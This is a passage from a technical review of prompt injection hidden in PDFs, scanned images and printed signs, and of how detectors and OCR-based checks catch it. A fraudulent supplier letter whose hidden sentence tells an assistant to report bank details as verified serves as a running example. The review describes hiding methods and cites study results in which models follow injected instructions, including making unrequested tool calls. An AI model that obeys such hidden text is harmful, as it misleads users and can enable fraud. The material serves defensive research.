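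Neither assistant visibly answered the request about its identity or complied with the signing request. Both solved the sixth problem and mentioned that it was missing from the printed quiz. Codex added that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions." Each assistant ran once on each version, and four answer sheets are too few to estimate a failure rate. But the test shows that an assistant can refuse hidden commands and still let hidden content change its work. The user asked for answers to the quiz, and the length of the quiz differed between the two versions of the file.

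A detector trained to find commands addressed to AI systems would probably fail to flag the sixth problem, because teachers often write sentences like it in quizzes. The evidence of injection is that the problem doesn't appear on the printed page, which a detector can't determine from extracted text alone.

### How PhantomLint compares the two versions

Murray's PhantomLint, the tool behind the collection of 113 documents with hidden instructions, directly compares the text a model reads with the text a person sees on the page. It reports a passage only if the passage is both suspicious and invisible, because some documents, such as Murray's own paper, quote injected instructions in visible text.

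1. It divides the document into blocks of text. Beforehand it enlarges the page area and switches on any hidden layers, so that text stored there is included.
2. It looks for suspicious spans in each block. A small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers compares each stretch of text with ten stock phrases, such as requests for a positive review. If nothing is similar enough, the tool moves on to the next block.
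3. For a block with a suspicious span, it draws the smallest region of the page that holds the block.
4. It runs OCR on that picture to find out which words are visible.
5. It lists the words that are in the block but missing from the OCR result, and joins neighbouring ones into spans.
6. It returns the overlap between the suspicious spans and the missing ones.

The order saves time because OCR is slow and most blocks never need it. Drawing only a small region improves accuracy, because in a picture of the whole page, hidden text would seem visible if the same words appeared visibly elsewhere.

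The OCR program that Murray used can also read almost-white letters on a white background, so the method would otherwise count text hidden from people as visible. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden instruction in all 26 files that Murray had made with different hiding methods, and at least part of the instruction in all 113 real documents. It raised no alarm on six documents where the instruction was visible. The remaining 3,257 were papers accepted at the ICML 2025 conference. PhantomLint wrongly flagged three of them, a false positive rate of about 0.092 per cent. OCR errors next to innocent phrases caused all three. With so few errors, the true rate for such papers could be from about 0.02 to 0.27 per cent. Scanned letters and poor photocopies would probably cause more OCR errors than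 clean conference papers.

The detection results are less informative. Most of the real documents came from searches for phrases like those on the tool's list, so a high success rate was likely. ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the published versions. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

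The tool's design makes some misses predictable. It examines only text that resembles its stock phrases, which excludes both a sixth quiz problem and the supplier's sentence 8, which asks for bank details to be reported as verified. Murray built the tool so that users can substitute a better detector at step 2, but even a perfect detector of instructions would miss a planted fact or a changed number. The tool also compares text word by word, without regard to order, so it reports nothing if a reading-order trick gives an innocent sentence a new meaning using the same words. For the same reason, it may return only part of a hidden passage when some of the passage's words also appear visibly nearby. Its average of 68 seconds per conference paper would be too slow for an assistant answering while a user waits.

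### A benchmark with harmless twins

If a test uses the same program to add hidden text to every contaminated file, a detector can score well just by recognising traces of the program. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (July 2026) designed the *CrackedPDFs* benchmark to rule this out. It contains 29,322 one-page PDFs built from 4,983 synthetic base documents such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain hidden instructions, with varied placement and lettering. The other 19,548 are harmless, and many are derived from the same base document as a contaminated file. All versions of a base document are kept together in either the training or the test data.

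Their best detector combines the extracted text with features of the file's structure, such as the number of text pieces placed off the page. They had first removed marker words that could have given the answer away. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 contaminated ones and flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its F1 score, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.960. Precision is the share of flagged files that are contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated files that are flagged. The detector gave all 973 contaminated files a higher score than their twins.

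PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, flagged a quarter of the contaminated files and had an F1 of 0.390. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that converting a PDF to plain text removes the evidence that an instruction was hidden. That is surely part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because their detector had trained on 23,766 files from the same generator and PromptGuard had not. Two models that used only structure also did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651. A simple word-counting model got a perfect score, but largely because of leftover marker words, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian excluded it from their main result.

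With a false positive rate of 4 per cent, the detector would raise about 400 false alarms for a company that receives 10,000 letters. A stricter threshold might reduce that number but miss some attacks. New hiding methods are a bigger worry. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data, the detector still did well on several of the omitted families. But on instructions spelled out through an acrostic, it ranked the contaminated file above its twin only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They did not test real documents, scans or adaptive attacks.

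### Choosing the reference text

A span-restricted detector returns start and end positions in a string, so whoever builds it must first choose the reference text, the stored string that code checks every returned span against. A PDF has at least two candidates for this text.

The text layer, as extracted by one particular program, is quick to obtain and usually has the exact characters the author typed. It also contains hidden passages, so the detector may find them. But if the detector returns sentence 8, which is white text on a white background, the clerk won't find it by looking at the page. The system should label the passage as invisible, which is itself a good reason to distrust the letter.

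The alternative is to render every page as an image and give the model the text that OCR reads from it. Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defence against split-view files, provided that the system does it for documents of any length. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge and another* describes this approach in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, which runs imported Word and PDF files through OCR so that hidden instructions never reach the model. OCR takes time and makes mistakes, and a single misread digit in an account number matters a great deal. It also picks up instructions printed in ordinary black type, so the system still needs a detector. And if OCR silently drops sentence 8, the clerk gets a summary of a fraudulent letter and never learns that its author tried to manipulate the assistant.

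Keeping both versions is therefore useful, with one as the reference text and a record of where the other differs. The clerk can then be warned about a changed account number, for example, even when the detector finds no instruction.

The reading model must receive the same string that the detector checks, whichever one the designer chooses. If the company extracts the letter's text, runs a detector on it, and then uploads the original PDF to a commercial service, the service will extract the text again with its own software and may find words that the detector never saw. This risk is realistic, since Liu and Ming made a four-page test file from which each of their 16 programs extracted a different set of strings. Deleting sentence 8 from the company's copy also has no effect if the model still reads the original file.

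The simplest arrangement is to extract the text once, store it, and send the stored string to both the detector and the reading model. This loses charts, photographs and signatures, which appear only in the page image. If the user's task depends on them, the model also needs the image, and the detector will not have checked any writing in it.

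## What changes when the instruction is written in an image?

Scanning or photographing a letter makes its words part of an image. A typographic injection is an injected instruction that reaches a vision-language model as writing inside an image. It needs no font tricks or hidden layers. If sentence 8 appears in plain black type on a scanned page, the clerk and the model can both read it, but a filter that searches text has no text to search.

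### From pixels to tokens

The vision encoder produces visual tokens by dividing the page image into small patches and passing information between them, so the token for one corner of the page can contain information about a sentence in another. The model can transcribe the words if the user asks, but it can also act on them without transcribing anything.

Li and colleagues note that early encoders worked on images of 224 to 384 pixels a side and could miss small characters. Newer encoders process pages at full resolution or in tiles, which made them useful for documents but also made attacks in small print workable.

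### Reading the words and following them

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, wrote instructions across a picture of a tiger and asked a range of models what the picture showed. Every model could report the words when asked about them. Of the open models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, followed an instruction to give a greeting instead of a description. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also followed a harder one, to pretend the animal was a cat. Zhu used a single picture, and the link between a model's size and whether it follows such instructions has weakened, since models with 4 and 8 billion parameters now follow many instructions in images.

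In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg compared the two channels on a larger scale. They gave four models 1,000 adversarial prompts, first as typed text and then as black letters on a white image. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
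| Image, 6-pixel letters | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 10-pixel letters | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Image, 20-pixel letters | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 20-pixel letters, rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| 20-pixel letters, heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Putting the prompt in an image cut the success rate to about a fifth for GPT-4o and by more than half for Claude, but hardly changed it for Qwen. Success rose steeply as letter size increased from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. Differences of a few points mean little, since a separate baseline with undistorted 20-pixel letters gave 43.4 per cent for Qwen instead of 48.2. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' figures, rotation halved the success rate for Claude, although they describe the model as relatively stable under rotation.

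These figures describe jailbreaking more than prompt injection. The prompts asked for harmful content, the user told the model to follow the instructions in the image, and the providers' guardrails were off. The study therefore measures whether models can read such writing and whether they refuse to follow it, but not whether they mistake text in a document for an instruction.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict success. A multimodal embedding model turns a text and an image into lists of numbers in the same space, and the distance between prompt *p* and image *I* is

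*d*(*p*, *I*) = ‖ *v*(*I*)/‖*v*(*I*)‖ − *t*(*p*)/‖*t*(*p*)‖ ‖

where *v* and *t* are the two embeddings. The distance is zero if they point the same way. Across the twelve letter sizes, a smaller distance went with more successful attacks, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the models. Each correlation rests on only twelve averages, however, and above 10 pixels the distance kept shrinking while success stayed roughly flat for most models. The distance seems mainly to register whether the letters are legible.

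In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, two of the same researchers, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), similarly conclude that the link depends on whether the model can read the text and whether it then refuses. They took 50 images with 6-pixel letters on which GPT-4o had resisted the attack. It could not read the text in 35 and refused in 10. After they altered the images to make them easier for models to read, only 10 were unreadable, but refusals rose to 28 and only one attack succeeded. In any case, a detector could not use the distance directly, because calculating it requires the attacker's text, which the detector is trying to find.

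### Why models obey images less, and when they don't

Models are more likely to follow a typed instruction than one in an image, which Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) attribute to training in *Render Before Reading*. Developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with typed examples, while images appear as material to describe. When the researchers gave six models two contradictory instructions, one typed and one in an image, the models followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often. They nearly always followed either instruction when it was given alone. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, instruction training raised the success rate of typed attacks from 2.4 to 69.0 per cent, but raised the rate for attacks in images only from 0 to 4.8 per cent.

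Developers can turn the gap into a defence by converting all untrusted text into images before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues tested this against a pool of attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts. On banking tasks, the share of cases in which at least one attack worked fell from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100 to 97.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Training can also weaken the protection. Three models became 13 to 19 percentage points more vulnerable to attacks in images after the researchers trained them on harmless instructions in images. Developers who train agents to work from screenshots may unintentionally cause the same change.

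This defence does not protect scanned letters, because the attacker's words are already in an image. Adaptive attacks on images also work against strong models. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that a single doctored image led GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each to make an exact, unrequested tool call in 47 per cent of tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent.

The comparison closest to the clerk's situation is *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), which tested six models on questions about 191 documents, each given both as text and as page images. Injected instructions told the model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. For every model, the first two kinds succeeded less often in images than in text. But Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its answer in 78 per cent of the image tests, while none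 of the other five did so in more than about 1 per cent. Testing only one kind of instruction could therefore have made Qwen look either safe or highly vulnerable.

A model can read an instruction in an image without following it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out only 38 per cent of the instructions to add a marker, although it correctly copied out 91 per cent when Liu and colleagues asked it to transcribe them from page images. Transcribing a page can also make a model more likely to follow an injected instruction. When the researchers ran OCR on the pages and gave Qwen the text, it carried out the first two kinds of instruction 42 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when it was given the images.

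### Writing in front of a camera

An attacker can inject instructions without supplying a file. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed instructions in the path of a small camera-equipped vehicle that took its directions from a model. They assumed the attacker didn't know what the user had asked for. On navigation tasks, the attacks succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and for most models the rate stayed high at night.

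Distance and angle mattered more. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 93 per cent at 1 metre to 36 per cent at 5 metres, and to 12 per cent when the camera was at a 60-degree angle to the text. The success rate at that angle was no higher than 31 per cent for any model, so the paper's description of the attack as highly robust to viewpoint is too generous. The models tested were also old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5.

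These limits probably protect a clerk very little, because someone photographing a delivery note holds the camera straight and fills the frame with the page, and the attack needs those same conditions. This is an inference, since Ling and colleagues tested vehicles and simulated scenes, not documents.

### Two texts in one place

A person and a model can read different words in the same image. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) used a font that overlays two texts letter by letter, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They showed 300 such images to ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read 99.7 per cent of the outlined texts and 96.3 per cent of the shaded ones. The models read most of the outlined texts, but none transcribed more than 1 per cent of the shaded ones exactly,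 even when the prompt explained how to find them.

When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished. The models then read 94 to 100 per cent of the shaded texts, and neither models nor people could read the outlined ones. The text a model reads can therefore depend on how much the software shrinks the image first. The experiment used one decorative font and no injected instructions, so it measured only reading. It still shows that a model's transcription can leave out words that a person can easily read.

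### What "verbatim" can mean

In a text document, ordinary code can check that a returned span matches the stored string. An image contains no string, so code has to check the span against a transcription. A reader *r* turns the image *I* into a string *T* = *r*(*I*), the detector returns a passage *s*, and code confirms that *s* occurs in *T*. This shows that *s* is on the page only if *r* read that part of the page correctly.

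If the model under attack also makes the transcription, the check proves nothing. An injected instruction can make the model write a false sentence into *T*, and that sentence will then pass the check. It can also make the model omit sentence 8 from *T*, which leaves no passage for the detector to return. This is a logical argument, but Liu and colleagues have measured how badly a model can fail at copying by asking Qwen to copy out injected passages without carrying them out. With typed documents, Qwen carried out the instruction to replace its answer in 89 of 90 cases instead of copying it. From page images, it copied about three quarters of these instructions correctly.

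Generative models also make transcription errors without an attacker. When İncidelen and colleagues told the models that each image contained two texts, some regularly returned a second text that was usually unrelated to the real one. Li and colleagues report that olmOCR 2, a document reader, invented text on blank pages because a programming error had left such pages out of its training data. The fault did not show up in the benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues found that two of three coding agents each solved a share of tasks 9 to 10 percentage points lower when they received files as images. They explain that an edit must match the source exactly, so one misread character can make it fail.

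### A recogniser that follows no instructions

The obvious remedy is to have a separate program do the transcription. A conventional OCR engine finds the lines of text, identifies the characters in each and returns them with their coordinates. PP-OCRv6, a 2026 example, has at most 34.5 million parameters. Such an engine isn't trained to carry out requests, so it should simply transcribe an instruction on the page, at worst with errors, though this is inferred from the design rather than from a test. A program with "OCR" in its name may still be vulnerable. HunyuanOCR-1.5 uses a single model to transcribe, translate and answer questions, and such a model might follow instructions on the page.

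Conventional engines should be the hardest to hijack, but they can be the worst at reading skewed pages. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues report, the conventional toolkit PP-StructureV3 scored 84.7 out of 100 on scanned pages but only 38.0 on skewed ones, while every generative system in the comparison stayed above 85 in all conditions.

The designer must also decide whether to send the reading model the transcript or the image. The transcript leaves out any writing that the engine missed, but Qwen obeyed transcripts far more often than images. Based on the figures for added markers and changed formats, a checked transcript would be safer than an unchecked image only if the detector missed fewer than about 3 in 100 injected instructions. For replaced answers, which Qwen produced in 78 per cent of image tests, the checked transcript would be safer even if the detector missed half. Both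 estimates assume that the instructions a detector misses are no more effective than the rest.

### Regions in place of strings

An image has no text string to quote, so a detector can instead return the corners of a rectangle. Code then crops the image to that rectangle and shows the crop to the clerk. The crop is verbatim because its pixels come straight from the page. It would also show the clerk both texts in an image like those of İncidelen and colleagues, where a transcript would give only one.

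However, the rectangle may be in the wrong place. Li and colleagues cite benchmarks in which general-purpose vision-language models are still weak at locating text. A conventional OCR engine gives more reliable coordinates, but only for the words it recognizes.

Liu and colleagues stopped the rest of Qwen's language model from using the tokens at the position of the instruction. This ended the attacks in typed documents, but in images, success at changing the answer's format only fell from 79 to 76 per cent, because the encoder had already spread the instruction over tokens elsewhere on the page. When they also replaced those other tokens with ones from a clean page, the attacks stopped. A system should therefore paint over the region containing the instruction before the encoder processes the image. Painting over all text gave the strongest protection in the tests by Ling and colleagues,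 but it also removed the signs that a navigating model needs, and it would leave a letter blank.

### Two independent readings

The remaining option is to transcribe the page with two readers and compare the results. PhantomLint does something similar when it compares a PDF's text layer with OCR, but a photograph has no text layer, so both readings must come from the pixels. If one reader is a vision-language model and obeys sentence 8 instead of copying it, its transcript will differ from the OCR engine's at that point, which would show where the instruction is. None of the studies above tested this arrangement.

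Ordinary reading errors would cause many false alarms. If each reader gets 2 per cent of words wrong, independently of the other, they will disagree on about 12 words of a 300-word letter. A system could ignore isolated words and flag only missing sentences, but then a single changed digit in an account number would go unnoticed.

Agreement between models is weak evidence when they miss the same text. The six models that missed the shaded text came from three companies, so comparing any two would usually have shown no discrepancy. Reading each image at two sizes would have revealed the second text, but the words of an ordinary letter also disappear at 64 pixels, so every page would look suspicious.

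Some disagreements between the engine and the reading model are more dangerous than others. If only the engine can read a line, the clerk loses some information. The greater danger is an instruction in a faint or skewed line that the engine misses but the model can read. If the model receives the image, the instruction reaches the model, and the detector can't find it because the transcript it searches doesn't contain that line.

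## What does a detector gain by returning only passages copied from its input?

Reference text from a PDF's text layer or an OCR engine is stored as an ordinary string, which code can compare with other strings without interpreting it. A span-restricted detector relies on this. A model, which an attacker may be able to mislead, proposes passages that look like injected instructions. A few lines of ordinary code then compare these passages with the stored text and return only those copied from it. No wording in the document can change what that code does.

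### A guarantee in two lines

Let *D* be the reference text, a string of *n* characters, and let *D*[*i*:*j*] be the stretch that starts at position *i* and stops just before position *j*. The detector's output is a set of pairs (*i*, *j*) with 0 ≤ *i* < *j* ≤ *n*. Code outside the model discards every pair that breaks this rule and copies out *D*[*i*:*j*] for the others. If the model returns a piece of text instead of two positions, the code searches *D* for that text and discards it if *D* does not contain it. The guarantee follows in two lines:

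1. Every string that leaves the detector is *D*[*i*:*j*] for some pair that the code accepted.
2. *D*[*i*:*j*] is a continuous stretch of *D*, so no string leaves the detector that was not already in *D*.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the attacker fully controls what the model writes. An attack success rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. The proof does assume that the code is correct, that *D* stays the same after the check, and that the detector outputs nothing but the spans. The last assumption is easy to break. The detector prompt in *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a paper on finding unsupported passages in models' answers, requests verbatim quotations with a category for each, and for some inputs a short explanation. A category is harmless if code checks it against a fixed list, but an explanation is free text, so a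 prompt injection detector that returned one would lose the guarantee even if every quotation were exact.

For the supplier's letter, the guarantee means the detector cannot make up a web link with data from the clerk's mailbox in its address, a claim that the bank has confirmed the account, or a command for the payment software. It can still copy any of these if the letter already contains them, and the fraudster who wrote the letter may have planted a false report in the hope that the detector quotes it. But the fraudster has to write that report before the detector runs, so it cannot include anything the fraudster does not already know.

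The guarantee that each returned span appears in the input does not extend to text made by joining spans. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of how well models find passages in transcripts, describes a case in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. It returned sentences that matched the transcript but were not consecutive. A search for the whole string rejects this answer, but a program that checks one sentence at a time accepts it.

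Ellipses cause the same problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had models support medical answers with quotations. They accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces appeared in the source in the same order, ignoring pieces shorter than ten characters. This rule is reasonable for measuring honest quotation, but if a letter says "The bank has not confirmed the new account", it also accepts "The bank has … confirmed the new account". A detector's code should therefore return each copied passage as a separate item.

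### An exact copy of the wrong passage

A detector that returns nothing for a contaminated letter still satisfies the definition, as does one that returns the delivery dates. If a detector returns sentence 8, the copy is still an instruction that another model might follow.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that a model can copy passages accurately but still choose ones that don't fully support its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of the claims. A second model judged the support and agreed closely with two human annotators. In one example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the passage it quoted recommended aspirin without mentioning when to start. Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Opus 5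 had read. When the second model searched those sections for passages to support the claims that lacked full support, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent.

These figures do not predict how many attacks a detector would miss, because finding evidence for one's own sentence is a different task from finding an injected instruction. But they show that a detector could pass every string check and still select the wrong passages.

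Even people disagree about which words belong to a selection. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) asked two annotators to select the passages that satisfied various instructions, such as finding everything relevant to a topic. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Injected instructions have unclear boundaries too. If sentence 6 of the letter is a polite lead-in that makes sentence 8 more persuasive, one careful reader might include it and another might not.

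### How much the output can reveal

A detector that cannot write its own sentences can still send a signal by choosing which passage to return. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A document of *n* tokens has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 spans, so a document of 4,000 tokens has 8,002,000, and choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 8,002,000, or about 23 bits. The table gives the upper limit for this and other kinds of output.

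| Output | Bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole document | 1 |
| One span in 4,000 tokens | 23 |
| Yes or no for each of 200 sentences | 200 |
| A set of ten spans in 4,000 tokens | 207 |
| A report of 200 free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 3,300 |
| Yes or no for each of 4,000 tokens | 4,000 |

A detector that returns only spans can still reveal a lot. If it may mark any combination of tokens, it has more possible outputs than one that writes a 200-token report, so a designer who cares about leaks has to limit the number of spans. The code should also sort the spans by position, because the order in which the model lists ten spans can carry another 22 bits.

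Leaks matter only if the detector has seen a secret and the attacker can see the output. Suppose the detector reads the supplier's letter together with the rest of the clerk's mailbox, which contains a six-digit login code. The code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and the choice of a single span could in principle convey it. The fraudster could see that choice if the company automatically returned rejected letters with the offending passage marked. The problem goes away if the detector reads only the letter, which contains nothing its author doesn't know, or if the result stays inside the company. If neither is possible, a yes-or-no answer reveals least, although an attacker who can send 20 letters could collect 20 such answers, in principle enough to convey the code.

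*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes agents that track how much information an output can carry. A yes-or-no output ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a fixed list and then a free string. A policy can then let an agent take an important action based on a yes or no about untrusted text, because the text can influence the action by only one bit. The same policy can bar the agent from acting on a free string from that source. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a similar idea to an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

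A span is hard to place in this ranking. Its two positions hold 23 bits, which limits what the detector can reveal about a secret. But the text between them can be long, the attacker may have written it, and the 23-bit limit doesn't restrict what it can do to a model that reads it. A program that only has to highlight or delete the passage can use the positions alone, without interpreting the attacker's words.

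### How often models miscopy

Language models process tokens and are unreliable at counting characters, so designers often have the model return the suspicious text and use code to find its position. This works only if the model copies the text accurately.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instructed fourteen models to answer 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and to copy each quotation word for word. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied only 44.8 per cent of its quotations exactly, and two other small models copied 56 and 62 per cent. The other eleven models ranged from 88.5 to 100 per cent. Opus 5 reached 99.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly.

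*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) reports lower rates for slightly older models answering 67 questions from a veterinary service. Excerpts appeared exactly on the lines the model cited in 93.3 per cent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 41.5 per cent for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 often shortened passages with an ellipsis, and allowing this raised its rate to 92.6 per cent. In the medical test, GPT-5.4 copied 94.3 per cent exactly and used no acceptable ellipses, so the instructions or the type of source may affect copying as much as the choice of model.

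Kartáč and colleagues also classified the unmatched excerpts, using a model that agreed with their own labels in 89 of 100 cases. For the strongest models, nearly all the unmatched excerpts had only formatting differences or were faithful paraphrases. Mistral Small paraphrased about 23 per cent of its excerpts and invented all or part of more than 14 per cent. Code could still repair a reformatted or paraphrased excerpt by finding the passage it came from, but an invented excerpt has no such passage.

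Long passages are harder to copy. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on contracts, scientific articles, program code and random character strings. On average, 51.9 per cent of the answers matched the target exactly. Some errors occurred in the middle of a passage, such as writing a small *p* for a capital *P* in a random key. In other cases, the model continued past the end of the passage or stopped too soon. On contracts, the three models averaged 13.7 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 56.0 per cent. The contract scores reflect more than copying errors, because the model also had to find the right clause and put it in a structured format.

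If the code silently discards passages that the detector miscopied, it loses attacks that the detector had found. For example, if the detector that caught 40 of 50 contaminated letters copied the passage exactly in 80 per cent of those cases, only 32 catches would remain and the false negative rate would rise from 20 to 36 per cent. The code should therefore treat a failed match as a warning and hold the letter for the clerk, without showing the text that the model produced. An attacker might then provoke failed matches to delay letters, but a delay does less harm than a fraudulent letter that passes as clean.

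None of these tests included an attacker. An injected instruction may be harder to copy than a guideline because the model may follow it instead. When asked to copy out instructions to replace its answer, Qwen3-VL-8B usually followed them.

### Eight ways to enforce the restriction

A designer can make the check more forgiving, or choose a kind of output that leaves nothing to miscopy.

| Method | What the model produces | What the code returns | Typical failure |
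|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A quotation | The identical stretch of *D* | Rejects a real find over one character |
| Match after normalising | A quotation | The original stretch behind the match | Rejects changed words |
| Longest common substring | A quotation | The longest stretch that *D* shares with it | Returns a fragment |
| Nearest span | A quotation | The stretch of *D* that differs least from it | Finds a "match" for an invented quotation |
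| Gapped pattern | A quotation | Everything from its first word to its last | Includes innocent text |
| Line or sentence numbers | Numbers | The numbered units | Returns whole units, or the wrong ones |
| Token labels | A mark for each token | Each unbroken run of marked tokens | Breaks a passage into pieces |
| Copy-constrained decoding | A quotation, from which code blocks any token that does not continue a stretch of *D* | The quotation | Starts or stops in the wrong place |

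In the first six methods, the guarantee holds as long as the code returns the characters stored in *D* and never the model's version of them. It fails if the program finds a near match and then returns the model's wording.

Normalising means removing unimportant differences from both texts before comparing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put characters into a standard Unicode form, converted capitals to lowercase, replaced curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and collapsed runs of spaces into one. They also deleted list bullets, table markup and the guidelines' reference marks. After these changes, a further 23.9 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched, but only 0.5 per cent more of Opus 5's, because nearly all of those were already exact. A detector that normalises must record where each remaining character came from so that it can return the original text.

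If the model changes one word in the middle of a sentence, normalising doesn't help, and the longest common substring is only the longer of the two unchanged parts. Amar and colleagues instead search for the span that needs the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions to turn it into the quotation. This can repair a dropped word or a light paraphrase. But even a quotation that the model invented has a nearest span, so the code needs to reject matches that require too many edits. Otherwise, the detector would flag a harmless sentence whenever the model invented a quotation.

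#### Line numbers

A model can avoid copying altogether by returning line or sentence numbers. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared this with quotation for answering clinicians' questions from hospital guidelines. For quotation, the model copied out the relevant sentences. For the alternative, it returned only line numbers from a numbered guideline, and code assembled the answer from those lines. On 96 questions about acute care, with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the line-number answers contained 94 per cent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83 per cent for the copied answers. But the line-number answers were more than twice as long, and only 54 per cent of their words belonged to the reference answers, compared with 79 per cent for the copied answers.

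The researchers had made those reference answers by selecting lines, which probably favoured the line-number method. On a second set of questions, which clinicians had answered in their own words, its advantage in coverage shrank to 57 against 53 per cent and was not statistically significant. Given national guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini returned an average of 441 words by line number and 69 by copying. A detector that returned similarly long passages by line number would flag a lot of innocent text.

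Line numbers can also be wrong. In the veterinary test, models had to cite the lines where each excerpt appeared. DeepSeek V3.2 copied 77.0 per cent of its excerpts exactly from somewhere in the source, but only 71.4 per cent from the lines it cited. If it had returned only line numbers, code would have copied the wrong lines in those cases with no sign of an error. The gap was under one percentage point for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A designer who asks for both a quotation and a line number can check one against the other, but this makes the output longer.

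Numbered units such as sentences have fixed boundaries, and whoever writes the document influences where they fall. If a fraudster puts an injected instruction and a delivery date in one sentence, a detector that returns sentence numbers must flag both or neither. For this reason, Amar and colleagues consider sentence numbers unsuitable for tasks that need spans of arbitrary length.

Token labels solve this because a classifier can mark exactly the tokens of the instruction without generating any text, so it can't make copying errors. Asking a general-purpose language model to repeat the whole document with labels inserted is less attractive because it takes a lot of compute for long inputs and makes copying errors possible again.

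#### Constraining what the model can write

Code can enforce copying while the model writes, instead of checking the quotation afterwards. At each step, it finds every place where the output so far occurs in *D* and blocks any token that does not come next in one of those places. If the block is absolute, the model can only produce text copied from *D*. This method requires access to the model's token scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

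Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on their three open models. With the rule, the models averaged 51.6 per cent, no better than the 51.9 per cent they averaged without it, because the rule does not determine where a quotation should start or stop. They scored zero on contracts, where they had to put the copied clauses inside JSON, a data format whose punctuation a strict copying rule leaves little room for. A detector could avoid this conflict if the model produced only the quotation and ordinary code added the formatting.

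Their own method, CopyGen, is more flexible. It works alongside an unchanged language model:

1. It measures how many of the latest output tokens also occur together in the source. If the stretch is long enough, a small trained component decides whether to start copying.
2. A second component proposes how many of the following source tokens to copy.
3. For each proposed token *x*, CopyGen computes a margin, Δ = *o*[*x*] − max *o*[*v*], where *o* is the model's score for each possible next token and *v* ranges over every token except *x*. A positive margin means that the model itself prefers the source token.
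4. A third component adjusts the margin up or down. CopyGen outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin is not above zero.

The adjustment helps because the scores are close when a model is about to copy a wrong token or run past the end, so a small correction can change the outcome. When it is copying correctly, the right token usually scores far higher than any other. CopyGen raised the average share of exact matches from 51.9 to 70.3 per cent. Further training on examples of the tasks raised it to 91.3 per cent without CopyGen and 95.2 per cent with it.

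CopyGen makes a detector more accurate but doesn't guarantee that its quotations appear verbatim in the source. When its first step finds too little overlap with the source, the model generates text freely, and an attacker could try to keep it doing so. A designer who wants the guarantee must still check the finished quotation against *D*.

### Sentence 8 under two kinds of matching

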